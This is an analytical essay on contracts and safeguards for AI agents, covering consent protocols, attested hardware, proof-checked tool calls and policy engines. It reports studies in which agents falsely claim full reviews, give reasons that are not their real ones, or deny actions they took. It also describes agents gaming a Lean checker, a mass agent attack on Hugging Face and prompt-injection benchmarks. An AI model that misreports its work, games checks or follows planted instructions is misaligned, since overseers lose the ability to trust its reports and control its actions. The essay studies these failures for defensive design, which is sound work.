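The agent can keep paying bills while the firm and the host discuss loans, which is better than losing the whole service. But it can no longer match invoices, even though that is clearly bookkeeping, because it can dispute only the whole clause and not just the doubtful use. Disputing a broad clause can therefore block most of the agent's work.

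The host also controls how much an agent loses by disputing a clause, because the host attaches the labels. If it also attached the data use clause to bill payments, an agent that disputed the clause would lose access to those. ACAP has no message that lets the host propose different wording, so the host would have to publish a new version of its policy.

### Why a new model has to consent again

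An agent that consented in January may run on a different model by March, and the new model may interpret "bookkeeping" more broadly. Each consent record therefore includes a hash of the agent's configuration, which covers the model's name, the list of tools and the settings that affect how the agent interprets terms, including its system prompt (the standing instructions). If the hash changes, the agent has to evaluate every clause again. It also has to consent again when the policy has a new version or when it starts acting for a different person.

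There is some evidence that the configuration matters this much. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open-weight models through 156 cases in a simulated bank, with five versions of the software around each model. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second instance of the model reviewed its acts, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. The five versions made no detectable difference for one DeepSeek model.

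A hash can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Kadaboina acknowledges that even a small edit to the prompt triggers fresh consent, and suggests that a later version might separate the two. The hash can also miss changes. Kadaboina's list of what it covers doesn't include stored memory, which grows every day in a bookkeeping agent. Huyut found that a long, harmless customer history raised the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 11.1%. The hash would also stay the same if the model provider updated the model without renaming it.

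### What the tests cover

Kadaboina tested the protocol's rules with a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of steps in a simplified version of a system. Seven of the nine properties it checked are safety properties, for example that no function runs without a consent record and that the agent never permits an act under a disputed clause. The other two are liveness properties, which require that outdated consent eventually leads to new consent.

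All nine held, but the check was limited to three policy versions, two versions of the agent's configuration and four adherence events. The bookkeeping agent could write four events before it had finished with one invoice. Kadaboina notes that the check isn't a proof for longer histories. It is still useful, because short histories often expose mistakes in rules this simple. However, it doesn't test whether the entries are true. An agent can meet the requirement that a permit come before every call even if its reason is nonsense.

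A Python implementation passes 35 unit tests of its hashing and record structure. On a laptop, hashing a policy of ten clauses took 19 microseconds, and checking a trail of 1,000 adherence events took 265 microseconds. Kadaboina compares these times with a typical remote call of 20 to 100 milliseconds and puts the overhead well below 1%. But these figures leave out sending the records over the network and verifying signatures, which the software can't do yet. In delegated mode, an extra exchange lasting 20 milliseconds would take about a thousand times as long as hashing the policy.

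The only demonstration used two agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. The first offered data analysis under three prohibitions: the second could not keep session data beyond a time limit, profile behaviour, or share data with third parties. The second agent stated that it wanted a marketing report without profiling, and Gemini marked all three clauses as understood and undisputed. The second agent then requested an analysis for the purpose `behavioural_profiling`, which the adherence check blocked, and another for `statistical_analysis`, which it allowed.

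The agent disputed nothing, so the demonstration didn't test partial consent. It also shows little about the agent's reasoning. Kadaboina lists three Gemini calls for reading the clauses and one for the analysis, but none for the adherence decisions. The reason recorded for the refusal looks like the output of a simple rule that compares the stated purpose with the forbidden one. An agent that profiled customers under the label `statistical_analysis` would have passed such a check.

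The consent record in the demonstration was also unsigned, and it remained valid until the next policy version. Under ACAP's definitions, changes on the agent's side don't affect the validity of a record with that setting. But one of the nine properties forbids any call after the agent's configuration changes, so the two rules appear to conflict.

For real use, Kadaboina recommends replacing Gemini with a parser that always gives the same answer, because two runs of a language model could interpret the same policy differently. This would make consent records reproducible. But it also weakens the original argument that agents can offer better evidence than people because they can reason about the text.

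### Can the reasons be trusted?

An adherence event proves at most that the agent wrote down a clause, a decision and a reason. The agent may not have considered the clause, or may have acted for some other reason. Kadaboina's claim that proof of adherence "proves agreement and compliance" is therefore too strong about compliance.

Agents do report work they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and compared their reports with records of what they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, though, and a seven-clause agreement is much easier to read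 than a code repository. The greater risk for the bookkeeping agent is probably repetition, since it may have to write a reason before each of 5,000 requests a day and the same sentence would fit nearly all of them.

Even an agent that reads the clause may give a reason that isn't why it acted. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system, and to explain the choice. Tafveez then changed one detail at a time and asked again. When the prompt mentioned a named report instead of scattered background records, the models reversed 48% to 80% of the selected decisions to skip the inspection, depending on the model. Only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the change.

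The opposite mismatch also occurred. When the stated probability of a problem rose to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 almost always mentioned it but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez chose cases in which a change could matter, and the report test had only 25 per model, so the percentages don't show how often explanations go wrong in general. The models did reliably name some real causes, such as the removal of the inspection's cost. An auditor reading an adherence trail couldn't easily tell which entries gave the real causes of a decision.

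Some false entries are easier to catch because the log of executed actions contradicts them. Huyut found 287 cases in which an agent broke the bank's rules, and in 26% of them the agent told the customer it hadn't taken the action it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the 14-day deadline, then said it couldn't cancel because the deadline had passed. The customer's scripted reply may have encouraged this, because it was written for an agent that had refused. A bank that read only the conversations would have counted these cases as correct refusals.

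A host that uses ACAP has such a log for its own functions and can find calls that have no adherence event or that the agent had recorded as denied. But like a host that uses VDAC, it can't see what the firm does with the data afterwards, so it can't check whether a stated purpose was true.

The reasons still have some use when the agent makes an honest mistake. If the agent recorded that it considered loan applications part of bookkeeping, the firm could see how it had misread the clause and correct the instructions. But free text is hard to check at scale. As Kadaboina points out, two agents can interpret the same clause differently without any program detecting it.

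### Whose copy counts

The agent writes the entries. Both sides should hold copies, but under ACAP the host's copy is authoritative. Kadaboina describes the record as the host's audit trail and legal protection. The firm's copy is independent evidence if the host's is missing or disputed.

Signatures would make it harder for the host to rewrite an entry, but they are optional. Each adherence event refers to the one before, so deleting an event from the middle leaves a visible gap, but deleting the latest events does not. Signatures wouldn't reveal a rewrite that both sides agreed to, so Kadaboina offers the option of storing hashes in an outside ledger.

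Kadaboina acknowledges the larger weakness, which is that ACAP assumes the agent fills in its records in good faith. The host can't verify even the configuration hash, because the agent reports that too. A malicious agent could mark a prohibition as understood and then break it. Kadaboina concedes that this would be worse than having no record, because it creates false evidence. But he argues that it would also make liability clearer, since a party that acknowledged a rule and then broke it has demonstrably acted in bad faith. That argument is reasonable for the host, but the firm might disagree if a model it rents wrote the acknowledgement.

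The trail also covers only the agent's conduct. The host writes no adherence events, so it never has to record why it opened the agent's memory or suspended the account. Of the sample's seven clauses, ACAP could document the agent's reasoning about the spending cap, the request limit and data use, but it adds almost nothing on uptime, memory privacy, deletion or exit.

Kadaboina expects the first users to be agents within a single organisation's trust boundary, where false records are less of a worry but the protocol is also less necessary. Between a small firm and an outside host, someone would have to verify the configuration independently. Remote attestation could do this, but Kadaboina leaves it to a later paper.

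## Protecting an agent from its host: from Telescript to attested hardware

Under ACAP, a host has to trust what a visiting agent reports about its own software, while an operator whose agent runs on someone else's machine has to trust the host. Programmers faced the operator's problem in the 1990s, when General Magic developed Telescript, a language for agents that travelled between computers.

### Permits for travelling programs

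Agents travelled because connections were slow and expensive. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) gives the example of a user who wants to delete old files from a distant server. With ordinary remote commands, deleting n files takes 2(n+1) messages, because fetching the list takes a request and a reply, and so does each deletion. Deleting 40 files therefore takes 82 messages. A Telescript agent travelled to the server once and deleted the files there. The `go` instruction packed up the agent's program and current state, and the agent continued from the next line at its destination.

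Each agent had a permit that limited what it could do, much like the spending cap and request limit in the sample agreement. A permit could allow or withhold an instruction, such as the one for creating more agents. It could also limit the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computation it used. Telescript blocked a forbidden instruction, but it destroyed an agent that exceeded a numerical limit. The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the region (a group of places with one operator) could each set a permit, and the strictest limit applied. If the owner allowed 600 seconds, the region 1,000 and the place 300, the agent's maximum lifetime was 300 seconds.

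An agent could also restrict itself. White's sample shopping agent allots 90% of its time and computation to the shop and saves the rest for the trip home. If it exceeds a limit it set for itself, it gets a warning but is not terminated.

The permit protected the host from careless or malicious agents. Telescript also restrained places to some extent, because the language gave a place no way to alter a visiting agent's private data. But the engine, the program that enforced these rules, ran on the host's own machine. According to a 1994 mailing-list note, *Info on Telescript*, a place apparently couldn't hold visiting agents to ransom unless someone hacked the interpreter, which a dishonest host could do. An agent could identify who ran a place and avoid those its owner distrusted, but once it arrived it depended on the host's good behaviour. In *Mobile agent security and Telescript*, General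 Magic's Tardo and Valente (1996) considered the security sufficient for a first generation of applications, "subject to certain operating restrictions".

### What a hostile host can do

In *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán write that researchers had worked extensively on protecting hosts from agents but had largely ignored how to protect agents from hosts. *Mobile Agent Security*, a 1999 guide by Jansen and Karygiannis for the US standards agency NIST, explains that a host can watch every instruction an agent executes and read all its unencrypted data. The host can also delay the agent, end it without telling anyone, or change a "sell" message to "buy". It can even learn from the agent's contacts. For example, if an agent talks to a travel agency, the host can guess that the agent's owner will soon be away from home.

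*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) describes an agent that visits two competing airlines to compare fares. The second airline can raise the first one's fare in the agent's notes. The first airline can retaliate by changing the number of seats the agent will book from two to 100. The agent then books up the rival's cheap seats, and later customers have to fly with the first airline.

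Farmer and colleagues also listed goals that looked impossible on an untrusted machine. The operator can't reliably tell whether the host has tampered with the interpreter, or whether it will run the agent correctly and to the end. The agent can't keep its code or the data it needs to use there private. It can't safely carry a secret key or a credit card number, because "Someone will peek." They advised operators to make important decisions on a trusted computer, and expected such an agent to reserve flights but not pay for them.

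The bookkeeping firm could follow that advice by having its own computer approve every payment over 100 euros. This would stop the host from quietly turning a 40-euro bill into a 4,000-euro one, but the host could still read the client ledger, which is stored on its machines throughout the contract.

### Encrypted formulas, expiry dates and traces

Three proposals for protecting an agent from its host appeared in 1998 in the book *Mobile Agents and Security*. In the most ambitious, Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin suggested having the host run an encrypted version of the agent's calculation without decrypting it. They disputed the general belief that only special hardware could keep a program's secrets from the machine running it.

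Suppose the firm has a secret pricing formula, 3x + 5, and the host has the value x = 10. The firm encrypts the 3 and the 5 with a method that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers without the key. The host adds ten copies of the encrypted 3 to get an encrypted 30, then adds the encrypted 5. It returns an encrypted 35, which only the firm can read. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that if the hidden formula is a signature method with a key built in, an agent could sign documents on a hostile machine without revealing the key. This answers one of Farmer and colleagues' objections.

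However, the method worked only for polynomials and ratios of polynomials, and nobody had yet built a system that used it, according to *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 2000). Cryptographers have since removed the first limit, but the newer methods are much slower. A more basic problem, as *Cryptographic security for mobile code* points out, is that only the owner of the code may learn the result. If the agent decides to pay a bill, the host's payment system can't read the decision and has to send it to the firm for decryption, which removes much of the benefit of running the agent on the host's machine. The host can also refuse to run the calculation, or run it repeatedly with values it chooses to learn about the formula.

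Fritz Hohl's own proposal from 1998 was less ambitious. The owner scrambles the agent's code so that an attacker needs time to understand it, and gives the agent an expiry date. If the scrambling resists an expert for three days and the agent expires after one, any password it carries is useless by the time someone finds it. This could work for any agent, not just one that computes polynomials. But two years later Hohl acknowledged that nobody knew whether any scrambling was hard enough to undo, or how to calculate a safe expiry date. The method also doesn't protect information that stays valuable after the agent expires, such as a client's address and salary.

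Giovanni Vigna gave up on prevention. The method in Vigna (1998), *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents*, detects tampering afterwards by having the host keep a record, or trace, of the agent's run. The trace lists each statement executed and any value that came from outside the agent. For an agent that adds up two invoices, it could look like this:

```
statement                   value from outside
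1  a = read(invoice 1)      a = 120
2  b = read(invoice 2)      b = 80
3  total = a + b            none
```

At the end, the host signs a hash of the trace and a hash of the agent's final state, here a total of 200, and passes both hashes on. It keeps the trace. If the firm later becomes suspicious, it asks for the trace, checks that it matches the signed hash, and reruns the agent with the recorded values. A host that changed the total to 250 would fail this check, but one that recorded the second invoice as 130 instead of 80 would pass, because 120 plus 130 is 250. The check also can't detect a host that reads the invoices and sells their contents.

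Traces also take up a lot of space, and nobody looks at them until something seems wrong. Language models would weaken the method further. Their answers would have to count as values from outside, because rerunning a model may not produce the same answer. If the host also supplies the model, as in Anthropic's managed service, it could invent an answer and record it in the trace as the model's.

### Hardware that keeps the host out

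Hohl mentioned tamper-proof hardware in 2000 but set it aside because no commercial application needed it and no manufacturer made it. Cloud computing later created the demand. Intel and AMD now sell server processors with a trusted execution environment, a protected part meant to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), this environment can keep a cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. It can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted.

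The sample agreement forbids the host to read the agent's memory. With this hardware, the firm and the host could turn the ban into something closer to a lock:

1. The firm and the host agree on an exact version of the agent's software, and the firm calculates its hash.
2. The host starts the software in the protected part of its processor, which encrypts the agent's working memory.
3. The software creates a pair of keys there. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which never leaves, can decrypt it.
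4. The processor issues a signed statement called a quote, which the host passes to the firm.
5. The firm checks the quote. If everything matches, it encrypts the client ledger with the public key and sends it.

The most important contents of the quote are as follows:

```
program      hash of the software and its settings
report data  the public key created in step 3
hardware     whether the firmware is a known secure version
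signature    chain leading back to the processor's maker
```

The firm checks the hash before sending any data. If the host starts an altered version that copies the ledger to another disk, the hash is different and the firm sends nothing. The firm relies on the processor's maker instead of the host. The agent encrypts its memory before storing it on an ordinary disk, so the host's backups contain only unreadable text. This provides the checkpoint between the host and its own disks that the memory privacy clause requires.

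The same quote could help with ACAP's unverified configuration hash. If the agent's system prompt and list of tools are part of the measured software, a host that the agent visits can confirm them without relying on the agent's own claims. The quote doesn't establish that the agent's recorded reasons are honest or that the software is any good. A program with a hidden administrator login still gets a valid quote, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the agreed hash. Checking each act against the agreement is a separate task, which the Airlock in Proof-Carrying Contracts is meant to perform.

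Even when the protection works as designed, the host sees which companies the agent contacts, and when. Any extract that the agent sends to an outside language model loses that protection unless the model also runs on attested hardware. Nvidia sells graphics processors with such protection.

Hosts have some reason to object. A host that can't read an agent's memory can't search it for signs of fraud. It also can't install an urgent security patch in the agent's software without changing the hash, so the firm has to approve every update and is responsible for any delay.

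### An agent with its own account

A small experiment applied these steps to the X account of TEE_HEE, an AI agent. The agent's builders came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project connected with the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots. Nous lists the release date as 29 October 2024.

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an attempt to show that no human was posting in an AI agent's name. With earlier AI accounts, the developer also had the password and could write or delete posts without followers noticing. The paper points out that a developer can promise to forget a password, but nobody can verify the promise.

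The developers therefore gave the account away in a fixed order. They handed the passwords of an email account and the Twitter account to a program in an Intel trusted execution environment. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password to one the program had generated. It then changed the Twitter password, linked the Twitter account to that email address, and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. It requested a quote, with the account's name in the report data, only after completing these steps. Anyone who had audited the code could conclude from the quote that the developers had locked themselves out.

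The program posted every 30 minutes. Its event loop, stored memory and passwords were inside the protected part, but the language model was outside it. The agent sent its questions to OpenRouter, an outside service that passes requests on to models, and the developers said they were trusting it to return genuine answers. Someone in control of that service could have written the posts without knowing the password. X's servers were also outside the protection, so the quote couldn't rule out interference by X.

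The developers also had the program print the passwords in a log after seven days, so that they could recover the account or pass it to a new agent. Nous Research describes the agent as "provably, fully-autonomous", but the attestation quote supports a narrower claim, that the developers had no password they could use to post during those seven days.

The timed release would be useful in a hosting agreement. The bookkeeping agent's software could send the firm an export of its memory on the day the contract ends, and the host wouldn't have to cooperate beyond leaving the machine running.

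### What the 2025 attacks broke

In the autumn of 2025, university researchers published three attacks on attested hardware. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which TEE_HEE used, protect a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Protection affected | What failed | Cost of equipment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | Secrecy and integrity of memory | Under 50 euros | Physical |
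| WireTap | SGX | Secrecy of the attestation key | Under $1,000 | Physical |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Nvidia's attestation | Secrecy of memory and attestation keys | Under $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the operating system |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Britain. Teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and also worked on TEE.fail. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the newest type. The TEE.fail researchers wrote on a website quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that they had in some cases extracted attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status".

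A stolen attestation key is worse for the firm than a loss of secrecy on one machine. The processor signs its quotes with that key, so anyone who has it can sign a false quote. Every check in step 5 could then pass, and the firm would send the ledger to an unprotected computer. A manufacturer can revoke a key it knows to be stolen, but a host that stole one for its own use would be unlikely to report it.

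In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel classed such physical attacks as outside what its products are designed to stop, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. SecurityWeek had described both companies as apparently unconcerned about Battering RAM for the same reason. This position is defensible if the danger is a remote hacker or another customer on the same machine. It is much less reassuring when the agreement is supposed to restrain the host, which has physical access to the servers and controls the operating system.

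The hardware still makes a breach harder. Without it, an employee with an administrator's password could open the ledger from home instead of needing equipment, some skill and time alone with the right server. Those requirements probably stop most merely curious employees at a large cloud company with guards, cameras and separate teams. They offer less protection at a small host with only one technician, who can easily find time alone with the servers.

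Intel (2025) advises those who rely on attestation to know how well a platform is physically protected. The main fields of the quote don't help with this because they don't include the machine's location or the names of people with access. The firm would need another clause, such as one requiring the host to keep the server in a data centre where an outside auditor tests the physical controls. The memory privacy clause would then rest partly on the processor and partly on the kind of audit report that hosts already offer.

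### Switching the machine off

Even perfect hardware can't stop a host from cutting the power. The virtual machine that ran TEE_HEE had no administrator login, but Nous Research acknowledged that an administrator could still stop the machine or unplug it. Farmer and colleagues had listed preventing this as an impossible goal in 1996. A trusted execution environment can keep data secret, but it can't make the host keep it running, so it adds very little to the sample's clauses on uptime and exit. A statute such as the EU Data Act can require a host to give notice before ending a contract, but notice doesn't prevent the host from shutting off the server.

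The firm can reduce its dependence on one machine by paying for several. Hohl describes a scheme in which independent hosts carry out the same step and vote on the result. With three hosts, one can cheat without changing the outcome. For a bookkeeping agent, this would roughly triple the bill and put the client ledger on three companies' machines. A nightly encrypted backup with a second company would be cheaper. If the host then shut down suddenly, the firm would lose a day's work and have to find a new host.

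A host can also interfere by restarting the agent from an old encrypted copy of its memory. If the copy is from yesterday and the agent paid an invoice this morning, it might pay the invoice again. Jansen and Karygiannis warned of a similar trick, in which someone copies an agent's purchase order and sends it several times. The spending cap limits the damage if the bank, or another party that didn't restart, keeps the running total. If the agent keeps its own total, the restart resets that too.

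### Deleting what the host has already read

Once someone has been able to read data, no record can prove that every copy is gone. The sample agreement gives the host 30 days to delete the agent's memory. Suppose the agent ran on ordinary machines, where the host could read everything. On day 30, the host deletes the files and sends the firm a signed log. The signature shows that the host made the statement, and the log may well be accurate about the copies the host knew of, but it can't rule out a forgotten backup or a copy on an employee's laptop. Even if the firm sent an inspector to search every disk in the building, the inspector would miss a copy stored elsewhere.

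If the host has only ever had the memory in encrypted form, nobody needs to find all the copies, because erasing one short key makes them all unreadable, including the forgotten ones. With attested hardware, the firm can also get some evidence that the key was erased. The agent's software creates the key inside the protected part of the hardware, never exports it, erases it on day 30 and signs a final statement that it has done so. The firm has audited the software and checked the quote, so it has good reason to believe that the software erased the key.

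The program's signed statement covers only the copy of the key that the program had. Jansen and Karygiannis discuss an older scheme in which an agent seals its results with a fresh key at each host and destroys the key before moving on, so that later hosts can't alter the earlier results. The scheme fails if a malicious host keeps a copy of the key. Attested hardware is meant to prevent such copying, but after the 2025 attacks the firm can't be certain that it did. A host that extracted the key in March could use it to read its old backups in August, even though the program's statement from July would still be true.

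Destroying the key also has no effect on text that left the protected part in readable form, such as extracts sent to a language model. And the host may keep the encrypted files for decades in case someone breaks the encryption.

Some hosts let customers manage the encryption keys themselves. The firm can then be sure that it has destroyed its own copy of the key. But on ordinary machines the host needed the key, or the decrypted data, every day to run the agent. If the firm destroys the key in July, the host can't use it to open the files in August unless it saved a copy. Destroying the key also doesn't show whether someone copied the ledger in March.

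The firm should also have its export before anyone destroys the key. If the only copy of the key is in the server's protected memory, the host can erase it by cutting the power. This would fulfill the deletion clause early, but leave the firm with an encrypted ledger that nobody can open. Keeping a second copy of the key at the firm's office prevents this, though anyone who stole that copy could read any encrypted backup the host had kept.

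## Proof-Carrying Contracts: blocking any act not proved to keep the agreement

Remote attestation can show the firm that its host started the agreed software, but not that the agent's next payment will keep to the agreement. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 700 agents had joined the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The attack grew out of a message board nobody had approved. A rule that an agent is able to break therefore can't be relied on to prevent anything.

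Proof-Carrying Contracts, the framework that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, puts a checkpoint called the Airlock between the agent and everything the agreement protects. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through a fixed list of tools. With every tool call, it must supply a proof that the call can't break the agreement. The proof is written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check it step by step. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise it blocks the call, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

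The framework builds on proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe. Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, and the framework leaves that work to the agent, which nobody has to trust.

### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. In shortened form, the terms are:

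```
at every moment
  committed spending, with fees  <= 2,000 EUR
  passport                       only to the consulate
  every booked hotel             rated at least 7 out of 10

goal
  hotels booked for nights 1, 2 and 3; visa granted
  then pay the 300 EUR escrow to the agency

otherwise
  if the visa is refused, or 30 days after signing,
  refund the 300 EUR to the family
```

The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the escrow, which is separate from the travel budget, before the work starts. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the two sides appoint an "expert", here an AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Its verdict counts as the truth under the contract.

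The agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The Airlock writes the statement the agent has to prove, which is that all three conditions will hold throughout the call, whatever the hotel's system returns. The booking could put an unrated hotel on the list, so the statement is false and the agent can't prove it. The agent then asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same rating, because the Airlock keeps the first answer.

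The agent then tries Hotel Aurora, which the expert rates 8, and requests one night for up to 900 euros. Its proof must cover every outcome the booking tool's description allows, including a refusal or a lost connection. In the most expensive case, the family commits 900 euros to a hotel rated 8. That is within the terms, so the Airlock makes the booking.

When the agent tries to collect its fee while the visa is still pending, it can't prove it has reached the goal, so the Airlock rejects the call. After the consulate grants the visa and all three nights are booked, the same call succeeds. The Airlock pays the agency 300 euros without asking the family, so the family can't withhold the money for finished work.

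It matters that the Airlock, rather than the agent, writes the statement to be proved. An agent that could redefine "the terms still hold" to mean "true" would always have a valid proof, but that proof would establish nothing about the terms. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited a Lean submission system by changing its notation.

The Airlock blocks the Belvedere booking without any information about the commission. But this also means it can't detect a bad motive behind a permitted act. If Belvedere had scored 7, the agent could have booked it for all three nights at the highest price the budget allowed.

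### The spending cap as a formula

The sample agreement limits the bookkeeping agent's payments to 200 euros a day. Ciliberto and colleagues work through a similar budget, using a ledger that the Airlock keeps. Each payment goes out as an instruction with a maximum amount, much like a single-use virtual card. Let b be the sum of today's maximums in the ledger, and q the maximum for the next payment, including fees. To make the payment, the agent has to prove:

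```
b + q <= 200
```

Suppose two bills arrive on the same day, and the payment provider may charge a fee of up to 2 euros on each.

| Payment | Bill | Highest fee | q | b before | b + q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 2 | 122 | 0 | 122 | Paid |
| Second | 77 | 2 | 79 | 122 | 201 | Blocked |

The bills add up to 197 euros, and with lower fees the day's total might have stayed under 200. The second payment still fails because the proof has to hold for the highest possible fees. The agent could reduce the second payment's maximum to 78 euros, which brings the total to exactly 200, but the provider would then have to refuse the charge if the fee exceeded 1 euro.

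The Airlock enters each maximum in the ledger before it contacts the provider and never lowers that entry, so a payment counts towards the cap even if its confirmation is lost. A retry uses the same identifier, so the provider treats it as the same payment. The agent also can't make two payments based on the same balance reading, because each proof has to refer to a reading taken after the agent's last call.

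The protection works through a chain of inequalities:

```
money charged <= maximums issued
              <= maximums in the ledger
              <= 200
```

The first of these depends on the provider never charging more than an instruction allows. If the provider tolerates small overruns, the ledger has to include the tolerance. The Airlock's software maintains the second, and the agent's proof establishes the third.

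The paper's budget covers a whole contract, so a daily cap also requires the parties to decide whether it limits each day's instructions or each day's charges. An agent could send an instruction for up to 150 euros on Monday evening that leads to a charge on Tuesday, when the agent can spend another 200. The firm's account could then lose 350 euros on Tuesday. The unused 150 euros has to count again on Tuesday if the cap limits charges, but not if it limits only instructions. The sample's wording, "agent's payments > 200 EUR per calendar day", doesn't specify which it limits.

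### Commitment and completion

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first, commitment, is that the terms hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, even during a call. The second, completion, is that a contract can end only in one of the agreed ways: it never starts, for example because the escrow is missing; it settles, which can happen only if the agent has reached the goal; or it terminates for an agreed reason, such as a refused visa. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination has to begin by then. The Airlock runs its own routine between the agent's calls, so it can refund the family even if the agent has stopped responding.

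Both guarantees hold for any agent, including one that is malicious or has been hijacked by a malicious email. They depend on the Airlock and its proof checker working correctly, and on four other assumptions, each of which could fail in the bookkeeping example.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Each tool's description covers everything the tool can do | Foreign payments carry a charge that the description omits |
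| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent can also pay with a card saved on a supplier's website |
| Outside services keep their commitments | The provider charges 210 euros on an instruction limited to 150 |
| The terms express what the parties meant | The cap covers payments but not orders on credit |

The practical way to repair the isolation assumption is to keep the payment credentials inside the Airlock and give the agent no other network route, except perhaps to its model provider. If the tools' descriptions included the saved card instead, the agent could break the cap during any call. It could then never prove that a call was safe, so the Airlock could enforce the cap only by blocking everything.

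Cryptography doesn't help much with the assumption about outside services. A signature can show that a confirmation came from the hotel, but the hotel may still cancel the booking. The paper suggests that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. Deposits or insurance could cover some of the losses.

The paper's definitions and proofs are available in Lean 4, together with the assumptions behind each result, so a mistake in the mathematics is unlikely. The proofs don't show that any particular payment provider respects its limits, because that depends on what the provider does.

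Ciliberto and colleagues did not evaluate practical use. Their travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs, and the paper contains no measurements of how long agents take to find proofs or how much useful work they complete. The researchers do say what an evaluation should measure, including the effort of writing the contract and the number of requests that expire before the agent has proved them. They also insist on reporting completed tasks, since a system that rejected every call would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

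### When the terms are exact but wrong

The Airlock can perfectly enforce a precise contract that still doesn't give the parties what they wanted. The paper's example is a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

The travel contract also has gaps. Three hotels in three different cities would satisfy it, because the goal only requires a booking for each night. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets its 300 euros back, but the terms don't require refundable bookings, so the family might still owe up to 2,000 euros for hotels it can't use. The agency would also lose its fee, even if it had made no mistakes. An agent that works for one side has a reason to look for gaps like these, and its proofs would still be correct if it exploited them.

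To reduce the problem, the paper proposes "formalizer" agents that would draft the terms, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy them but that nobody would want, such as the trip with mismatched dates. People are probably better at rejecting a bad example than at spotting a missing condition in a formula. The parties could also start from templates that others have reviewed.

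Experts can also be manipulated. A hotel could write its description to get a higher score from the rating model, and the contract would treat the inflated score as true. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and manipulative cases before signing.

The sample's data use clause would also need an expert to judge whether a loan application counts as bookkeeping. The expert's verdict has an advantage over the self-written reasons in an ACAP record, because both sides choose the expert and the verdict comes before the act. It is still one model's opinion, and using it in a proof doesn't make it more accurate.

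### Policy engines

A policy engine also checks every call, but it applies fixed rules instead of requiring a proof. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one for AI agents. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, for example that the agent may send messages only to Alice. The engine blocks any call that no rule allows.

Writing rules for every task by hand would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A separate program called a solver then compares the old rules with the new ones. The new rules take effect automatically unless they allow something the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them. Only 6% of the updates in the tests needed approval.

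Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and files an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The approver in these tests accepted every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model, but the engine doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

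*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, and that malicious text could cause the update mechanism to relax them. The solver addresses the second problem only if the approver is willing to refuse such changes.

The sample's daily cap doesn't fit Progent's rule format well. A rule can limit the size of a single payment, but it doesn't keep a running total. After a payment of 122 euros, the language model would have to lower the limit for the next one from 200 to 78. If it didn't, the solver wouldn't flag the omission, because unchanged rules allow nothing new. Raising the limit back to 200 the next morning would count as an expansion and need approval.

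Ciliberto and colleagues use the travel budget to illustrate a more general weakness of fixed rules. A limit of 600 euros a night keeps three nights under 2,000 euros, but it also rejects one night at 900 followed by two at 500, which would cost 1,900. With proofs, the agent can choose any combination that stays within the total. Ciliberto and colleagues also show that the proof requirement allows every call that any safe rule could allow, given the same tool descriptions and the same view of the situation.

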